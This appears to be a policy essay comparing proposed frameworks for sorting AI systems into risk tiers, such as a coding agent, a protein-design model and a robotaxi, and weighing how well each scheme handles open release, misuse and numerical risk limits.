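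Autonomy is a weaker indicator of misuse risk. A person who wants help with a weapon can carry out the steps themselves, so a passive model may be all they need.

### Combining the criteria

Toh and Jain of the SAFE AI Foundation propose assessing four aspects of a system: its capability, its autonomy, its domain, and its declared use and safety record. The system gets the highest tier that any of the four indicates. Under FLI's counting, by contrast, a narrow, passive system can score no more than one point, however dangerous its subject is.

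Their tiers determine who may use a system:

- **Tier 1** is for learning. Anyone may download the model and use it anonymously.
- **Tier 2** is for research and development. Users may have to register and accept monitoring, with stricter conditions for more capable systems.
- **Tier 3** is for frontier and other high-consequence systems. Only vetted organisations get access, their use is logged, and nobody may publish the parameters.

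In Liu and colleagues' ARC framework, which companies use to grade their own agents, a single score of 3 out of 3 also decides the tier. The lowest tier requires a score of 1 on every dimension. Applying both schemes to the test cases takes some judgement because neither gives exact cut-offs.

| System | Toh and Jain | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Tier 3: offered for autonomous operation | Tier 3 if the user can only watch, otherwise at least Tier 2 |
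| Protein-design model | Probably Tier 3: biological design | Probably Tier 2: confidential laboratory data |
| Game player | Probably Tier 1: little consequence | Tier 1 or 2 |
| Hiring screener | Probably Tier 2: business automation | Probably Tier 3: regulated personal data |
| Robotaxi | Tier 3: offered for autonomous operation | Tier 3: autonomous, with irreversible actions |

Toh and Jain's scheme separates ESM3, the protein model, from the game player, while FLI's tiers do not. Under the first scheme, EvolutionaryScale would have to take the downloadable version of ESM3 off the internet, but could keep offering the larger versions through its servers if it vetted users and logged what they did.

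The finished coding agent is in Tier 3, but its base model only answers prompts and is well below the frontier, so capability and autonomy would put it in Tier 2, where open release is sometimes allowed. If the base model were openly released, an attacker could download it and build the Tier 3 agent. Toh and Jain would let a regulator move a system up a tier if its safeguards are removable, which might prevent this. But anyone can remove the safeguards of almost any open model for a few hundred dollars, so applying that rule consistently would end most open releases in Tier 2, which Toh and Jain want to preserve.

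ARC has no dimension for subject matter, so its classification of the protein model depends on whether the person filling in the form thinks of misuse. A laboratory that considered only routine use would score its model low on nearly everything. If the laboratory also considered what a thief could do with a design, it would give the model a 3 for scale of harm and put it in the top tier.

The framework also puts many agents in its upper tiers. Of the seven typical kinds of agent that Liu and colleagues score, four are in Tier 3, three in Tier 2 and none in Tier 1. Tier 3 should arguably have five, because the rubric gives a 3 to any agent with full authority to execute transactions, yet the example purchasing and payments agent scores 1 for its authority to act. A company can tolerate some excess caution with its own software, but a government that copied the method would soon have too few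 reviewers.

### Tiers based on modelled risk

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports a proposal from an Oxford meeting of experts that tiers should instead reflect expected harm, meaning how likely each kind of harm is and how severe it would be. Developers would estimate the risk before training, test the model during and after training, and reassess it after release if its abilities or the threats changed.

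They would also add a safety buffer to allow for error. Suppose society accepts a 1% chance of some serious harm, and a developer estimates the chance at 0.6%, give or take half a percentage point. The true figure could be 1.1%, so the model belongs in the higher tier until better evidence narrows the range.

For the coding agent, this method rightly puts the effort before release, since reassessment afterwards would achieve much less. The base developer would have to model what attackers could do with the parameters, including with tools that others might add. Caputo and colleagues accept that some systems should not be deployed if attackers can remove the safeguards.

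The protein model is harder to assess this way. Caputo and colleagues note that the final abilities of specialised biological models are hard to predict from compute and data. An estimate would also need information about how many people have both the laboratory skills and the wish to cause harm, and governments are more likely than a protein company to have that information.

There is little evidence that any of these schemes would work better than the simpler ones. Toh and Jain's curves relating capability to access are illustrations, Liu and colleagues' scores are hypothetical, and Caputo and colleagues call the science of AI risk management immature. Nobody seems to have checked which schemes would have flagged the systems involved in a set of past incidents. The 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude Code allows one crude comparison. Autonomy and compute rules would probably have put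 Claude Code in a high tier, while use rules would not. But a high tier would not necessarily have prevented the misuse, which happened on a closed system whose developer already had safeguards.

The best-supported part of the combined schemes is the advice to assess open models as if they had no safeguards, because several experiments have shown how cheaply people can remove them. The evidence for the numerical estimates is much weaker. Levy and Perl observe that no major AI framework sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk, whereas aviation rules allow a critical function such as flight control to fail no more than once in a billion hours. They propose that a regulator set such a limit and that testers estimate an AI system's failure rate by sampling its responses to slightly altered inputs.

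The method was demonstrated on an automatic braking system. It assumes that failures are random and excludes deliberate attacks, so it could help a regulator assess a robotaxi's ordinary driving, but not estimate how likely someone is to use a coding agent to attack a hospital or a protein model to design a pathogen.
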